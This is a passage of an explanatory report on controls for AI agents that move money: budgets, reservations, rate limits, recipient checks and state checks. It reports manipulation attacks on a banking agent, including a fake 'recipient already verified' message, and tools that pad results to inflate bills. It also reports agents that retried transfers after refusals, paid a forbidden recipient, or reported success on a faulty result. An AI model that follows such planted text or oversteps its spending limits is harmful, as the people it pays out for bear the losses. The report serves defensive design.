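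An agent working alone doesn't have this problem. In Khan's tests, a four-line Python counter worked as well for a single agent as a specialized budget library written in Rust. The library helps when a developer makes a mistake with several agents, because a program that copies a budget, or spends from it after handing it on, won't compile. But that protection covers only one running program, so the retailer's ten copies of the refund agent need a shared database that adds an amount to the total only if the result stays under the cap.

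Another approach is to divide the budget in advance, so that no two agents draw on the same total. In Ye and Tan's framework, an agent can give parts of its budget to sub-agents, but the parts can't add up to more than it has. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning whatever a finished sub-agent didn't use to a common pool. In 50 research tasks, each done by a team of three agents, the software never allocated more than the team had. Agents could still spend more than they were allocated, as did the agent in the same experiment that used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000.

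Dividing a budget can also leave money that no sub-agent can spend. If the ten sub-agents split the remaining $2 equally, each gets 20 cents and none can make a $1.50 call. The same thing happened when Khan split 60 units three ways. Each sub-agent received 20 units, but the control required 31 for a call, so all the work stopped with nothing spent. With a budget of 100 units, each share was large enough and all three calls succeeded.

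### Holding money for a payment in doubt

The control layer has to treat a timeout as a possible payment. Suppose the retailer has settled $24,800 in refunds against a $25,000 budget when the agent sends a $150 refund and the connection fails. If the control layer releases the $150 reservation, the budget appears to have $200 left, and the agent can issue another refund for that amount. If the first refund did go through, the second brings the total to $25,150.

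The same reasoning applies to a signed transaction, such as a blockchain transfer. The network may process it long after the sender has submitted it and given up waiting, so the reservation has to last until the transfer completes or becomes impossible.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, build this rule into a gateway that handles every model and tool call. Its ledger always satisfies an equation that, with its three kinds of unspent funds combined, reads:

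cap = settled spending + reservations in progress + unspent funds.

A reservation moves an amount from the last term to the middle term, and settlement moves the actual cost to the first. If the gateway can't tell what happened to a call, it leaves the reservation in the middle term and doesn't blindly resend the call. The ledger counts only model tokens, but a retailer could keep the same kind of ledger for refunds.

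The drawback is that payments whose outcome is unknown slowly fill the budget. If an hour's refunds time out during an outage, they tie up about $750 until someone checks them. Letting these reservations expire after, say, ten minutes is a reasonable compromise for a model call that costs a few cents. With refunds, though, expiry repeats the original error of freeing money that may already have been paid out, so a person or program should release the money only after checking the payment ledger.

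### When the estimate is wrong

Refund reservations are exact, but reservations for model calls usually set aside too much. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. Across 5,190 calls, it reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times. A company that pays in advance and runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each would have to set aside about $3,000 to cover $500 in actual costs.

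Large reservations also stop work that the budget could have covered. In a trial with a 5-cent cap and 40 small tasks, the system completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent only 4.04 cents. At that cost per task, perfect estimates would have allowed about 27. An estimator that learns from earlier calls reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Exact token counts brought it close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay wouldn't matter for an agent that handles one refund every few minutes.

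Reservations can also be too small. Many models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and the provider charges for these tokens without returning them. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. A limit on the answer's length may not cover them, in which case the control layer's worst-case estimate is too low. For such models, Khan recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control, with the budget as a second defense. The budget then has to reserve enough for all the reasoning that the limit allows, and Khan observed reservations 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

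Settlement has a similar weakness, because it usually relies on the provider's report of how many tokens a call used. Software may lose part of that report when someone cancels an answer midway. In Khan's simulation, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap when providers reported half the true cost. When they reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the real bill after every third call reduced the average excess to 23%. The simulation doesn't show how accurate real providers are, but it is a good reason to treat the reported cost as provisional until the bill arrives.

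### Attacks that run up the bill

An agent may also overspend because of a denial-of-wallet attack, in which an attacker makes the victim pay for useless computation. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a malicious tool returns long but plausible results. Every call to the model includes the conversation so far, so the provider charges for each result again with every later call.

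If the first prompt contains P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 tokens.

With a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens per tool result, 20 calls process 230,000 tokens, of which 190,000 are results from earlier calls. Doubling the number of calls to 40 raises the total to 860,000, almost four times as many. In the experiments, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, while every ordinary session the researchers could price cost 2.5 cents or less.

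Zhang and colleagues propose four triggers, two of which matter most for budgets. At its middle setting, the cost trigger ends a session when total spending passes 10 cents. It stops later calls but not the one that exceeds the limit. The growth trigger stops the agent if one step adds more than 10,000 tokens to the prompt, or if a step adds more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the length of the first prompt.

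The growth trigger can fire before an agent has spent much money. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the four triggers together stopped all of them, and the growth trigger was almost always the first to fire. It also fired by mistake in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. An attacker who knows the rule can make the prompt grow slowly or induce the model to write long answers, which cost more. The other triggers are useful in these cases. In seven sequences built to test all four triggers, the highest cost before a stop was 10.5 cents. The attacks in both tests were recorded or constructed, so no attacker was adapting to the defenses as they ran.

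### What a cap does to useful work

A budget that stops waste also stops some legitimate work. In 24 long tasks given to a small model from Mistral, a fixed cap of 10 cents let the agent complete 13 and cut off 9 before they were done. Zhang and colleagues then tried a budget that starts at 10 cents and rises to 13 and then 16 cents as separate software confirms that the agent has reached milestones. The agent's own reports of progress don't count. With this budget the agent completed 22 tasks, the cap interrupted none, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

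Part of that gain must come from the larger budget. The experiment had no group with a flat cap of 16 cents, so it can't show how much came from checking progress. The progress rule does have an advantage over a flat 16-cent cap, because it still stops an agent at 10 cents if the agent is getting nowhere.

Chen and colleagues measured the same trade-off under attack. Their system divides a task into parts and gives each part a token budget once, so a retry can't obtain new funds. A separate pool pays for a limited number of attempts to recover. They compared it with an agent that had the same task plan but none of these controls, using simulated customer-service tasks and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash model. These were the results at the strongest level of each attack:

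| Attack | Tokens saved | Task success without the controls | Task success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in up to four tool results | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| One very large tool result | 76.9% | 3 points higher | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

Budgets alone don't explain these savings, because the system also limited the size of tool results and shortened the conversation between parts of the task. Without attacks, the system used about as many tokens as the unprotected agent and succeeded equally often. Averaged over all attack levels, its success rate was between 55% and 64% with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it. An agent that halts when its budget runs out may therefore waste most of the budget it has already used.

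Ye and Tan report the most striking saving, but their token cap probably did not cause it. Their contracts set several limits, including on tokens, tool calls, time and rounds of work. On 70 programming problems, agents with a contract used 90% fewer tokens on average than agents without one. But the contracted agents averaged 3,461 tokens against a budget of 50,000, so the token cap can rarely have stopped them. Likelier explanations are that they had three rounds instead of six and received reminders of what remained. The success rate was 52.9% with contracts and 60.0% without, a difference that could be chance.

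A refund cap that is too tight delays money the retailer owes. After a product recall, customers might be due $40,000 in one day, and a $25,000 cap would leave $15,000 of it unpaid. The retailer could use a budget that grows with verified progress. When the agent reaches $25,000, a clerk would check a sample of the day's refunds and, if they are correct, release another $5,000.

### PayPal's model gateway

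PayPal runs budgets at a much larger scale. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that connects the company's staff and software to more than 100 models. As of September 2026, the gateway served over 12,000 developers and processed about 200 billion tokens a day.

The gateway keeps a running total of each person's spending on each model, by day, week and month. A budget rule names some models, a period and a threshold, and the gateway calculates

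utilization = spending on those models in the period ÷ threshold.

For example, a rule might allow each developer $200 a month on the most expensive models. A developer who has spent $130 on one and $50 on another is at 90%, a typical point for a warning email. At 100%, the gateway can block further requests for those models until the next month, while cheaper ones remain available. A rule can also pause a person's access for a set number of hours. This happens only once per budget period, so the person isn't paused again immediately after returning.

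Because the totals already exist, a new rule also counts earlier spending, so a monthly cap introduced on the 20th could block many developers at once. PayPal therefore starts new rules in shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates and records what a rule would do but doesn't block anything. Administrators can also test a draft rule against the current month's spending. Shadow mode is a good way to find a threshold that is too low, but it can't show how an agent will respond to a refusal.

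The gateway rejects requests if the service that makes the decisions is down. It also blocks a request if there is an error in evaluating a spending rule, unless the rule is in shadow mode. If a new set of rules fails to load, the gateway keeps the last set that worked. Only metrics collection fails open, meaning that requests can still go through when it fails.

In a benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and about 11 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. This is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. But the benchmark used a simulated model, and its description mentions login, model lookup and credentials but not budget checks, so the delay could be longer with budgets turned on.

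Sasidharan and colleagues, who work at PayPal, do not describe reserving part of a budget before a request runs. The gateway checks a person's total before each request but adds the cost only after the response, which creates the race condition. If a developer with $1 left starts ten agents and each makes a $2 request at the same moment, all ten can pass, leaving the developer $19 over budget. That error is probably acceptable for a monthly allowance on model use. The paper is evidence that such a system can run at scale, but it doesn't show that the budgets reduce spending, because it gives no figures for how much they saved or how often they blocked someone.

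The personal budgets also wouldn't cover the retailer's refund agent if it ran as a business application, because PayPal governs such applications through a separate registration. More importantly, the gateway caps only what people spend on models. A companion system, the MCP Hub, controls which tools an agent may access, and PayPal is still working on extending the gateway to tool calls.

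## Velocity monitoring of how fast an agent acts

A runaway agent can spend a day's budget within minutes, so the retailer also needs to monitor how fast the agent acts. Card companies have long monitored the velocity of transactions to detect fraud, and the retailer can adapt many of their rules to agents.

### What card companies count

Criminals who have stolen or guessed card details often test them with small purchases. *Protect the Payment System from Account Testing and Fraudulent Authorizations*, by two Visa directors (Hui and Verdurmen, 2016), describes two versions of this. In a brute-force attack, the criminal tries one security code after another on the same card, so a limit on declined attempts per card works well. In account testing, the criminal usually tries each card in a large batch only once, so the shop sees an unusual number of attempts but no single card does. Hui and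 Verdurmen therefore suggest applying the limit to each shop or terminal and setting it above normal peak volume.

The choice of key, the attribute the software groups events by, matters as much as the threshold. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) recommends counting by IP address, device and email, and investigating sudden spikes above the daily average.

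Payment processors offer such counts as built-in settings. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules*, the guide for its Braintree service, gives the example of rejecting card checks once there have been seven with the same customer email within 15 minutes. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists hourly, daily and weekly counts by card, customer, email and address, with separate counts for approved, blocked and declined charges. Stripe's counts stop at 25, which is enough for a shopper but too low for an agent that makes 400 refunds a day.

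### Keys for agents

An IP address is a poor key for the refund agent because all ten copies may run on the same server. Even with human shoppers, Adyen's *Standard risk rules* warns that a shared address may only mean that two people use the same office network. The retailer could use these keys instead:

| Key | What to count | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refunds by each copy and by all ten together | A runaway loop |
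| Person represented | Refunds for one customer, whichever copy handled them | A customer who has learned to manipulate the agent |
| Recipient | Refunds to one card or bank account | Several customer accounts paying the same thief |
| Tool | All calls to the refund tool, including refused ones | An agent that keeps trying after a refusal |
| Action type | Money returned by refund, store credit or voucher | An agent that switches to a substitute |

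The retailer needs a total across all its agents as well as a count for each one. Adyen, a payment processor, applies its velocity rules to each merchant account and doesn't combine the counts across a company's accounts. If the retailer did the same with its ten copies of the agent, a limit of 30 refunds an hour for each copy would allow 300 an hour in total.

Some faults show up only when a limit counts actions by a combination of keys. An example rule in Nexi's *Ruletype 2*, a guide from another processor, allows five transactions in 12 hours for each pair of customer and billing country. The retailer could similarly limit each customer to two refunds a week while allowing many more order lookups.

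A velocity rule also works only if the key it counts by is present and correct. Braintree tells merchants to make sure every transaction includes the fields their rules use. With agents, the control layer should take the customer and agent identities from the login session, not from the model.

### Windows and buckets

Velocity limits commonly use one of three algorithms. All three require the control layer to check and update the count in one indivisible step, as it does when reserving part of a budget.

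```
fixed window, at most L per hour:
    if a new hour has begun: count = 0
    if count >= L: refuse
    otherwise: count = count + 1 and allow

sliding window, at most L per hour:
    delete every recorded time more than an hour old
    if L times remain: refuse
    otherwise: record the current time and allow

token bucket, capacity B, refill r per hour:
    tokens = min(B, tokens + r × hours since last update)
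    if tokens < 1: refuse
    otherwise: tokens = tokens - 1 and allow
```

The fixed window is the simplest, but it can let through twice the limit around the boundary between two windows. With a limit of 60 per clock hour, an agent can issue 60 refunds between 9:58 and 10:00 and another 60 between 10:00 and 10:02. That is 120 refunds in four minutes, worth $24,000 at $200 each. Braintree's counters reset this way when their window ends. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the open-source Python library `limits`, describes a version in which the window starts at the first request. This only moves the boundary, so an agent could still issue one refund at 9:00, 59 just before 10:00 and 60 just after.

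A sliding window closes the gap because it always covers the last 60 minutes. Its cost is storage, since the software has to keep the time of every action it allows. That was too expensive for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites. Cloudflare engineer Julien Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, explains an approximation that needs only two counts:

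estimated rate = previous period's count × share of that period still inside the window + current count.

Suppose a website received 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. A 60-second window still covers three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimated count is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5 requests. Cloudflare analysed 400 million requests and found that limits based on this estimate wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them.

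The approximation assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spaced, which may not be true of a faulty agent. If the agent issues 60 refunds just before 10:00, the formula counts only three of them by 10:57 and allows 57 more in the new hour. That makes 117 refunds within an hour, although the formula does prevent a second burst right after 10:00. The retailer has no reason to accept this error, because enforcing a limit of 60 an hour exactly requires storing only 60 timestamps.

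A token bucket allows a short burst and then holds the agent to a steady rate. Each refund uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds B tokens and refills at r tokens an hour, the agent can make at most B + r × t refunds in *t* hours. With a bucket of 60 refilled at 30 an hour, the agent can make at most 90 refunds in the first hour, or $18,000 at $200 each. Without a limit, an agent making one $200 refund every two seconds would pay out $360,000 in that hour.

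The runaway agent loses $12,000 of the $18,000 in about two minutes, by which time it has emptied the bucket. It then gets one token every two minutes and can keep losing $6,000 an hour, so an empty bucket should also alert a person.

Rate limits built for web traffic may be too loose for actions that move money. Amazon's API Gateway limits requests with token buckets, but AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes these limits as targets that traffic may sometimes exceed. Cloudflare updates its counts in the background to avoid slowing requests, so some excess requests can get through before a limit takes effect. A few extra page views do no harm, but a system that limits refunds should count each refund before sending the money.

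### Telling an unusual hour from a busy one

A limit of 60 refunds an hour is more than three times the agent's normal rate, so a moderate fault could continue without reaching it. The retailer can also compare each hour's refunds with a moving baseline, such as the average for the same hour on recent weekdays, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large. A lower alarm threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

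For the refund agent, the cost can be calculated. If 400 refunds a day arrive independently and at a steady average rate of 16.7 an hour, the number in any hour, N, follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N > 30) = 1 − the sum, for n from 0 to 30, of e^(−16.7) × 16.7^n / n! ≈ 0.0011.

A normal agent would exceed 30 refunds in about one hour out of 930, or once every 39 days. One false alarm every few weeks is manageable, but a company with 100 such agents has 2,400 agent-hours a day and would get about 2.6 false alarms every day. Staff who investigate several false alarms a day may start to dismiss them. Raising the threshold to 35 reduces the company's total to about one every 15 days, but it also lets each agent issue up to five more bad refunds an hour unnoticed.

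Real traffic is less regular than this. If all 400 refunds fell within 12 daytime hours, they would average 33.3 an hour, and about two out of three of those hours would pass 30. The alarm would then be useless unless the baseline accounted for the time of day. A token bucket handles this pattern better. If it started full, the bucket of 60 could supply up to 420 refunds over those 12 hours, so it would run out only on a day somewhat busier than average.

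An hourly threshold is also slow to detect a small, lasting increase. Suppose a fault raises the agent's rate from 16.7 to 25 refunds an hour. Most hours still stay below 30, and it takes about seven hours on average for one to go over. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds such changes sooner by adding up small excesses:

new sum = max(0, old sum + refunds this hour − 21).

The 21 is roughly halfway between the normal rate and the faulty one. A normal hour pulls the sum towards zero, while an hour with 25 refunds adds 4. If the alarm goes off at 20, an agent making exactly 25 refunds an hour triggers it after five hours. With steady traffic, the company with 100 agents would average fewer than one false alarm every three days under this rule.

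However, the CUSUM depends on an accurate normal rate. If legitimate refunds rise to 25 an hour because the retailer is selling more, the alarm will keep going off until someone changes the 21.

### Busy seasons and new agents

A limit that suits an ordinary week can be far too low in January, when customers return their Christmas presents. If refunds triple to 1,200 a day, a bucket refilled at 30 an hour can supply only about 720, and the other 40% have to wait. Setting the limit for the busiest week avoids the delays but leaves it too loose for the rest of the year. The retailer would do better to schedule a higher limit in advance, with an end date.

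It could also compare refunds with returned parcels. If both triple, the ratio stays the same, whereas a runaway agent would issue refunds without any parcels arriving. Similarly, Hui and Verdurmen advise banks that serve merchants to suspend and investigate credits that have no offsetting sale.

A moving baseline adapts automatically to a busy season, but also to a slowly growing fault. Bad refunds that push the total up by 10% a week would double it in just over seven weeks, yet no week would look very different from the one before. A fixed ceiling above the baseline limits how far the total can rise.

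A new agent has no history to compare with, so the retailer could start with the refund rate of the clerks who did the work before, set a low limit, and raise it as checked refunds turn out to be correct. The whole group of agents should also share one bucket. Otherwise, ten new copies, each with its own full bucket of 60, could pay out $120,000 almost at once.

Payment companies have a harder time tracking an agent's velocity because anyone could register a new agent under a new name. In September 2026, Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag* reported that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were developing a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. It would make every agent traceable to a verified operator, cardholder or company, so velocity counts could be tied to a stable identity. The companies had not published a technical specification or timetable.

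### Slow, hold or block

An unusual rate is often legitimate, so the control layer needs milder responses than a block. Adyen's velocity rules add to a payment's risk score, which also reflects other checks. Visa recommends random pauses to slow attacks that depend on speed. Braintree advises merchants to have a new rule send emails at first, and to switch it to rejection only after confirming that it works. PayPal's model gateway similarly tests budget rules in shadow mode.

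The refund agent could have three levels of restriction. Above 20 refunds an hour, the control layer delays each refund by a minute. About one normal hour in six will trigger this delay, but it does little harm. Above 30, a clerk has to approve each refund. When the bucket is empty, the control layer blocks further refunds and alerts a manager.

Delays can cause an agent to repeat a request. If the refund tool doesn't respond for a minute, the agent may treat the call as failed and send it again. The control layer should immediately reply that the refund is pending and detect any repeat of the request.

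The approval queue needs a limit as well. A clerk who spends two minutes on each refund can review 30 an hour, but a runaway agent can request 1,800 in the same hour, which would take the clerk 60 hours to review. Once 20 refunds are waiting, the control layer should refuse new ones.

### What velocity monitoring misses

A monitor that counts payments won't catch a single large wrong transfer. If a purchasing agent pays a $50,000 invoice to the wrong account and makes no other payment that day, its payment rate is normal. Only a limit on the size of each payment, a check of the recipient or an approval could stop the transfer.

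Splitting a transfer into smaller payments defeats a limit on each payment. For example, a thief with many customer accounts could obtain fifty refunds of $150 through the retailer's ten copies of the agent. Every refund is below $200, and each copy issues only five, but the total is $7,500. If the money all goes to one card, adding up refunds by recipient reveals the theft. If it goes to many cards, the retailer has to look for something else the refunds share, such as a delivery address, and add them up across all agents and recipients.

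Card-fraud rules include versions of this check. Adyen can flag a card that a different shopper has used within the last three months, and Braintree can count how many customers use the same card. Linking shoppers more broadly catches more thieves but also flags more innocent people, such as the residents of a large apartment building.

A fault can also stay just below the limit. Suppose the agent issues 25 mistaken $200 refunds an hour. The bucket refills at 30 an hour, so it never empties, and the retailer loses $5,000 an hour, or $120,000 a day. The $25,000 daily budget stops the agent after five hours, or after six if a clerk has released the extra $5,000. A limit of 500 refunds a day would help much less, because the agent would reach it only after 20 hours and $100,000 in refunds.

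The retailer can catch this fault sooner by counting dollars instead of refunds. Adyen offers a rule on the total amount a shopper spends in a period, and a token bucket can also hold dollars. The agent normally refunds about $750 an hour. A bucket of $3,000, refilled at $1,500 an hour, would allow for busy hours but run out after about 51 minutes of this fault. After that, the agent could pay out at most $1,500 an hour.

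If the agent issued 25 wrong refunds an hour at the usual $45 each, neither kind of bucket would stop it. The refunds would total $1,125 an hour, or $27,000 a day, so the daily budget wouldn't stop them for about 22 hours. The CUSUM would detect the higher count, but it would miss 17 wrong refunds an hour made in place of the usual correct ones, because the rate would be normal.

### Caps and recipient lists in APort Vault

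*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a control that checks each payment before it happens. The test used attacks from a public contest, held between March and August 2026 with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to send money to someone its policy didn't allow. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions and replayed them against 14 models in a simulated bank, sometimes with only the attacker's last message and sometimes with the whole conversation.

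Each attack belonged to one of five policy levels. Level 1 allowed payments to anyone, up to $50,000, and Level 5 allowed none at all. The levels between them had lists of approved recipients:

| Level | Approved recipients | Most per payment | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Three | $2,500 | None |
| 3 | One | $500 | Daily cap |
| 4 | One | $1,000 | Caps, audit code and a safeguard against duplicates |

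At these three levels, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of the 69,297 runs with it. They still made a successful payment in 25,370 of the runs with the check.

The attacks are less varied than these totals suggest. All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and one session produced 67 of them. Allowing for this, Uchibeke estimates that the true failure rate with the check could be as high as 0.38% per session. The most successful trick was a fake message suggesting that the agent had already verified the recipient. It worked on seven models when they received the whole conversation, but it did not affect the check, which looks up the recipient in the policy and ignores the conversation.

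The check refused 187 of 25,640 transfer calls. Of these, 148 had a forbidden recipient, 13 broke a limit, and the others had an invalid amount or no audit code. People were trying to reach a forbidden recipient because that was the aim of the contest, so these counts don't show that recipient lists matter far more than caps. Uchibeke's main measure also excludes amounts, so an excessive payment to an approved recipient would not have counted as a failure.

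A recipient list also doesn't show that a payment is justified. At Level 4, the check allowed 24,872 transfer calls that the models made in response to attacks. The money went to the approved recipient, and Uchibeke did not judge whether the reasons given for the payments were genuine. Only a cap would limit the loss from those payments.

The experiment does not test a rate limit, because it replays separate conversations and a velocity rule needs a stream of payments over time. It does provide one reason to count refused calls. At Level 5, the check refused all 9,385 transfer calls that the models made in 4,960 runs, so the models often tried again after a refusal. However, the instructions at that level told them to call the transfer tool.

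Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, though most of the data is public and the main result comes from the recorded payments, not from anyone's judgment. The study also included no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment.

For refunds, the obvious recipient list contains only the card that paid for the order. Limiting refunds to that card would stop a thief from redirecting someone else's refund, and would cause the retailer little trouble apart from the occasional customer whose card has expired. It would not stop an agent from refunding customers for goods they kept.

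### Controls on agents that buy things

Payment networks are adding similar controls for agents that shop. In June 2026, Visa connected its network to ChatGPT so the chatbot can make purchases with a user's card. The safeguards include spending limits, required approvals and approved merchants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). In one example instruction in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce*, a customer asks an agent for black running shoes and sets a $150 limit.

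AP2, an open protocol for agent payments, records such instructions in a mandate that the companies handling the payment can check. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user restrict the payee, the range of amounts and the card or account. A user can also let the agent pay repeatedly, under set conditions and within a total budget. These conditions are the part of the mandate closest to a velocity rule.

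Mastercard has a comparable system called Verifiable Intent. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, software enforces the constraints on amount, payee and merchant when the purchase happens, but the product's name, brand, color and size are only descriptive. The system could therefore stop an agent from paying $300 for the shoes, but not from buying the wrong size.

Companies can also use controls that weren't designed for AI. Visa offers a "Spend Velocity Rule" for business cards, along with rules on location, merchant type and business hours. Visa's *Getting Started* describes a related service that restricts a card to suppliers the company has validated. A company could give its purchasing agent a card with both controls, and they would apply even if the agent bypassed the company's gateway.

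There is little experience yet with how well these controls work for agents. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reported in November 2026 that Mastercard's chief executive still considered the volume of agent purchases insignificant overall, though it was growing every week. The controls also protect people whose agents spend money in shops. The refund agent works for the shop and sends money to customers, so the retailer has to set most of the agent's limits itself.

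## Checking the real state before an action

An agent looked up order 81 at 10:00 and found no refund. A clerk refunded $40 at 10:02, and the agent refunded another $40 at 10:03. Budgets and velocity limits would both allow the duplicate refund because the amount is small and the pace is normal. Only a state check, which compares the agent's information with the authoritative record, can catch the mistake. The check needs to compare different things depending on how the agent's information came to be wrong.

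### How an agent comes to believe something false

The most obvious cause is that the world changes after the agent reads it. A tool result shows the state at one moment, but it stays in the conversation after that state has changed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe an agent that maintains a shop's software. The agent reads that orders of 100 or more get free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

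Liu and colleagues tested three recent models on 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changed right after the agent read it. The models answered all 40 correctly when the file never changed, but only 15 to 24 when it did. Telling the agent that the file had changed raised the number of correct answers to between 23 and 31. In one model's runs, the notice helped mainly when the agent reread the file. The agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

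Software that replaced the old text, or removed it and made the agent read again, produced 40 correct answers with every model. It also used fewer tokens than the notice did. These tasks forced a change after every read, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. The software detected only edits made through one tool, and it didn't correct plans or summaries that the agent had already based on the old text. If the refund agent has already concluded that order 81 deserves a refund, updating the order in its conversation may not change that conclusion.

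Agents don't reliably recheck the current state on their own. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that changes the situation partway through a task, many agents repeated the old plan with similar tool calls. Others adapted but never checked whether the result met the new requirements. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models notice when later information implies that something they remember is no longer true, and whether they act on it. The best model scored 55.2%.

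Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, can also erase information the agent once had. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that coding agents could recover their progress by rereading their files. They could not recover rules that existed only in the conversation this way, and on one benchmark the first summary dropped about one of the task's three rules. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that seven models never broke a rule while it was in the conversation, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. Chen deliberately made the summaries short, which increases the loss.

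Both studies concern rules, but a summary can drop facts in the same way. It might keep "the customer wants a refund on order 81" and omit that a clerk has promised to handle it. Storing such facts in a separate memory creates another problem, because they can become outdated. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. The retailer can avoid this problem for balances and refund status by having the agent read the ledger every time.

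Several agents can each do their own job correctly and still produce the wrong result together. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run many programs together. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty software version. The other had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second copied the service before it was repaired. Both reported success, but the trial copy still contained the faulty version. The result would have been correct if either agent had finished before the other started. A rule against two agents changing the same object wouldn't have prevented the error, because they changed different objects.

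Finally, the agent may misread a value that is correct and current. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a trading agent that reads 15.500 ETH, an amount of cryptocurrency, as 15,500. Some countries write decimals with a point and others with a comma. The resulting order would be worth about $40 million. Reading the number again would probably produce the same mistake, but a cap on order size would block the order.

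### Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 gift

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holding of a token. Its owner, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Pash had given the agent a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to send to people who begged it for money.

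Then its session crashed because one message contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed, and the provider rejected every further request. Before compacting a long conversation, OpenClaw, the framework that ran the agent, normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk, but this conversation never reached that step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent recovered its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the knowledge that its wallet already held 52 million tokens.

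A stranger soon asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in another cryptocurrency). The agent bought roughly $300 of its token and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens it found there for the ones it had just bought and sent all of them, which were worth about $450,000 on paper.

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the transfer at about 53 million tokens, worth about $441,000 at the quoted price. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers at that price. The $441,000 figure therefore greatly overstates what the agent could have raised by selling the tokens all at once.

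ForkLog reported a competing explanation, one user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw number from the software interface and sent 52.439 million. The two accounts may overlap. The transfer emptied the wallet, so the misread number was probably the wallet's balance, and in both accounts the agent treated its entire balance as the gift. Pash's account is more detailed and comes from the person who ran the agent.

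A simple rule would have caught either mistake:

amount sent ≤ balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase.

At the paper price of just under a cent, $300 buys about 35,000 tokens. If the wallet held 52,000,000 tokens before the purchase and 52,035,000 after it, the agent may send at most 35,000, and the control layer would block a transfer of all 52,035,000.

Rereading the balance wouldn't have helped, because the agent had just read it correctly. Its mistake was about where the tokens had come from, which a single reading can't show. The control layer has to record the balance before the purchase, since an agent that has lost track of its holding may also fail to check it. The difference between the balances before and after will still be too large if someone else sends tokens to the wallet between the two readings, so the quantity on the purchase receipt is a safer limit.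 A cap on each transfer would also have prevented most of the loss.

### Checking after a restart

The new session was dangerous partly because the agent seemed to have recovered. Pash writes that within minutes it was indistinguishable from the version that had crashed. It could still give tokens away.

A restart should therefore trigger a state check. The control layer can block every call that changes something until it has read the relevant records and added them to the new session. For the refund agent, these would include the open cases, the refunds already made on each order, the remaining daily budget and any payments whose outcome is still unknown. Lobstar Wilde would have needed its token balance in the session before it bought anything. The same check makes sense after compaction.

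Asking the agent to save its knowledge before a crash is less reliable. OpenClaw's saving step started when the conversation neared its maximum length, so it did not run when an unexpected error occurred.

A narrower rule prevents an agent from changing any record it hasn't read in the current session. Reddy and colleagues included this rule among their gates for airline bookings. Of the 90 calls it refused, 70 were changes that were not part of the correct solution, and 20 were legitimate. The rule would not have prevented Lobstar Wilde's error, because the agent had read its balance in the new session but misinterpreted it.

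### The gap between check and use

Even a correct reading can become stale while the model decides what to do. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 simulated tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, a later tool call relied on something an earlier call had read, so an error was possible, but this figure does not measure how many errors occurred.

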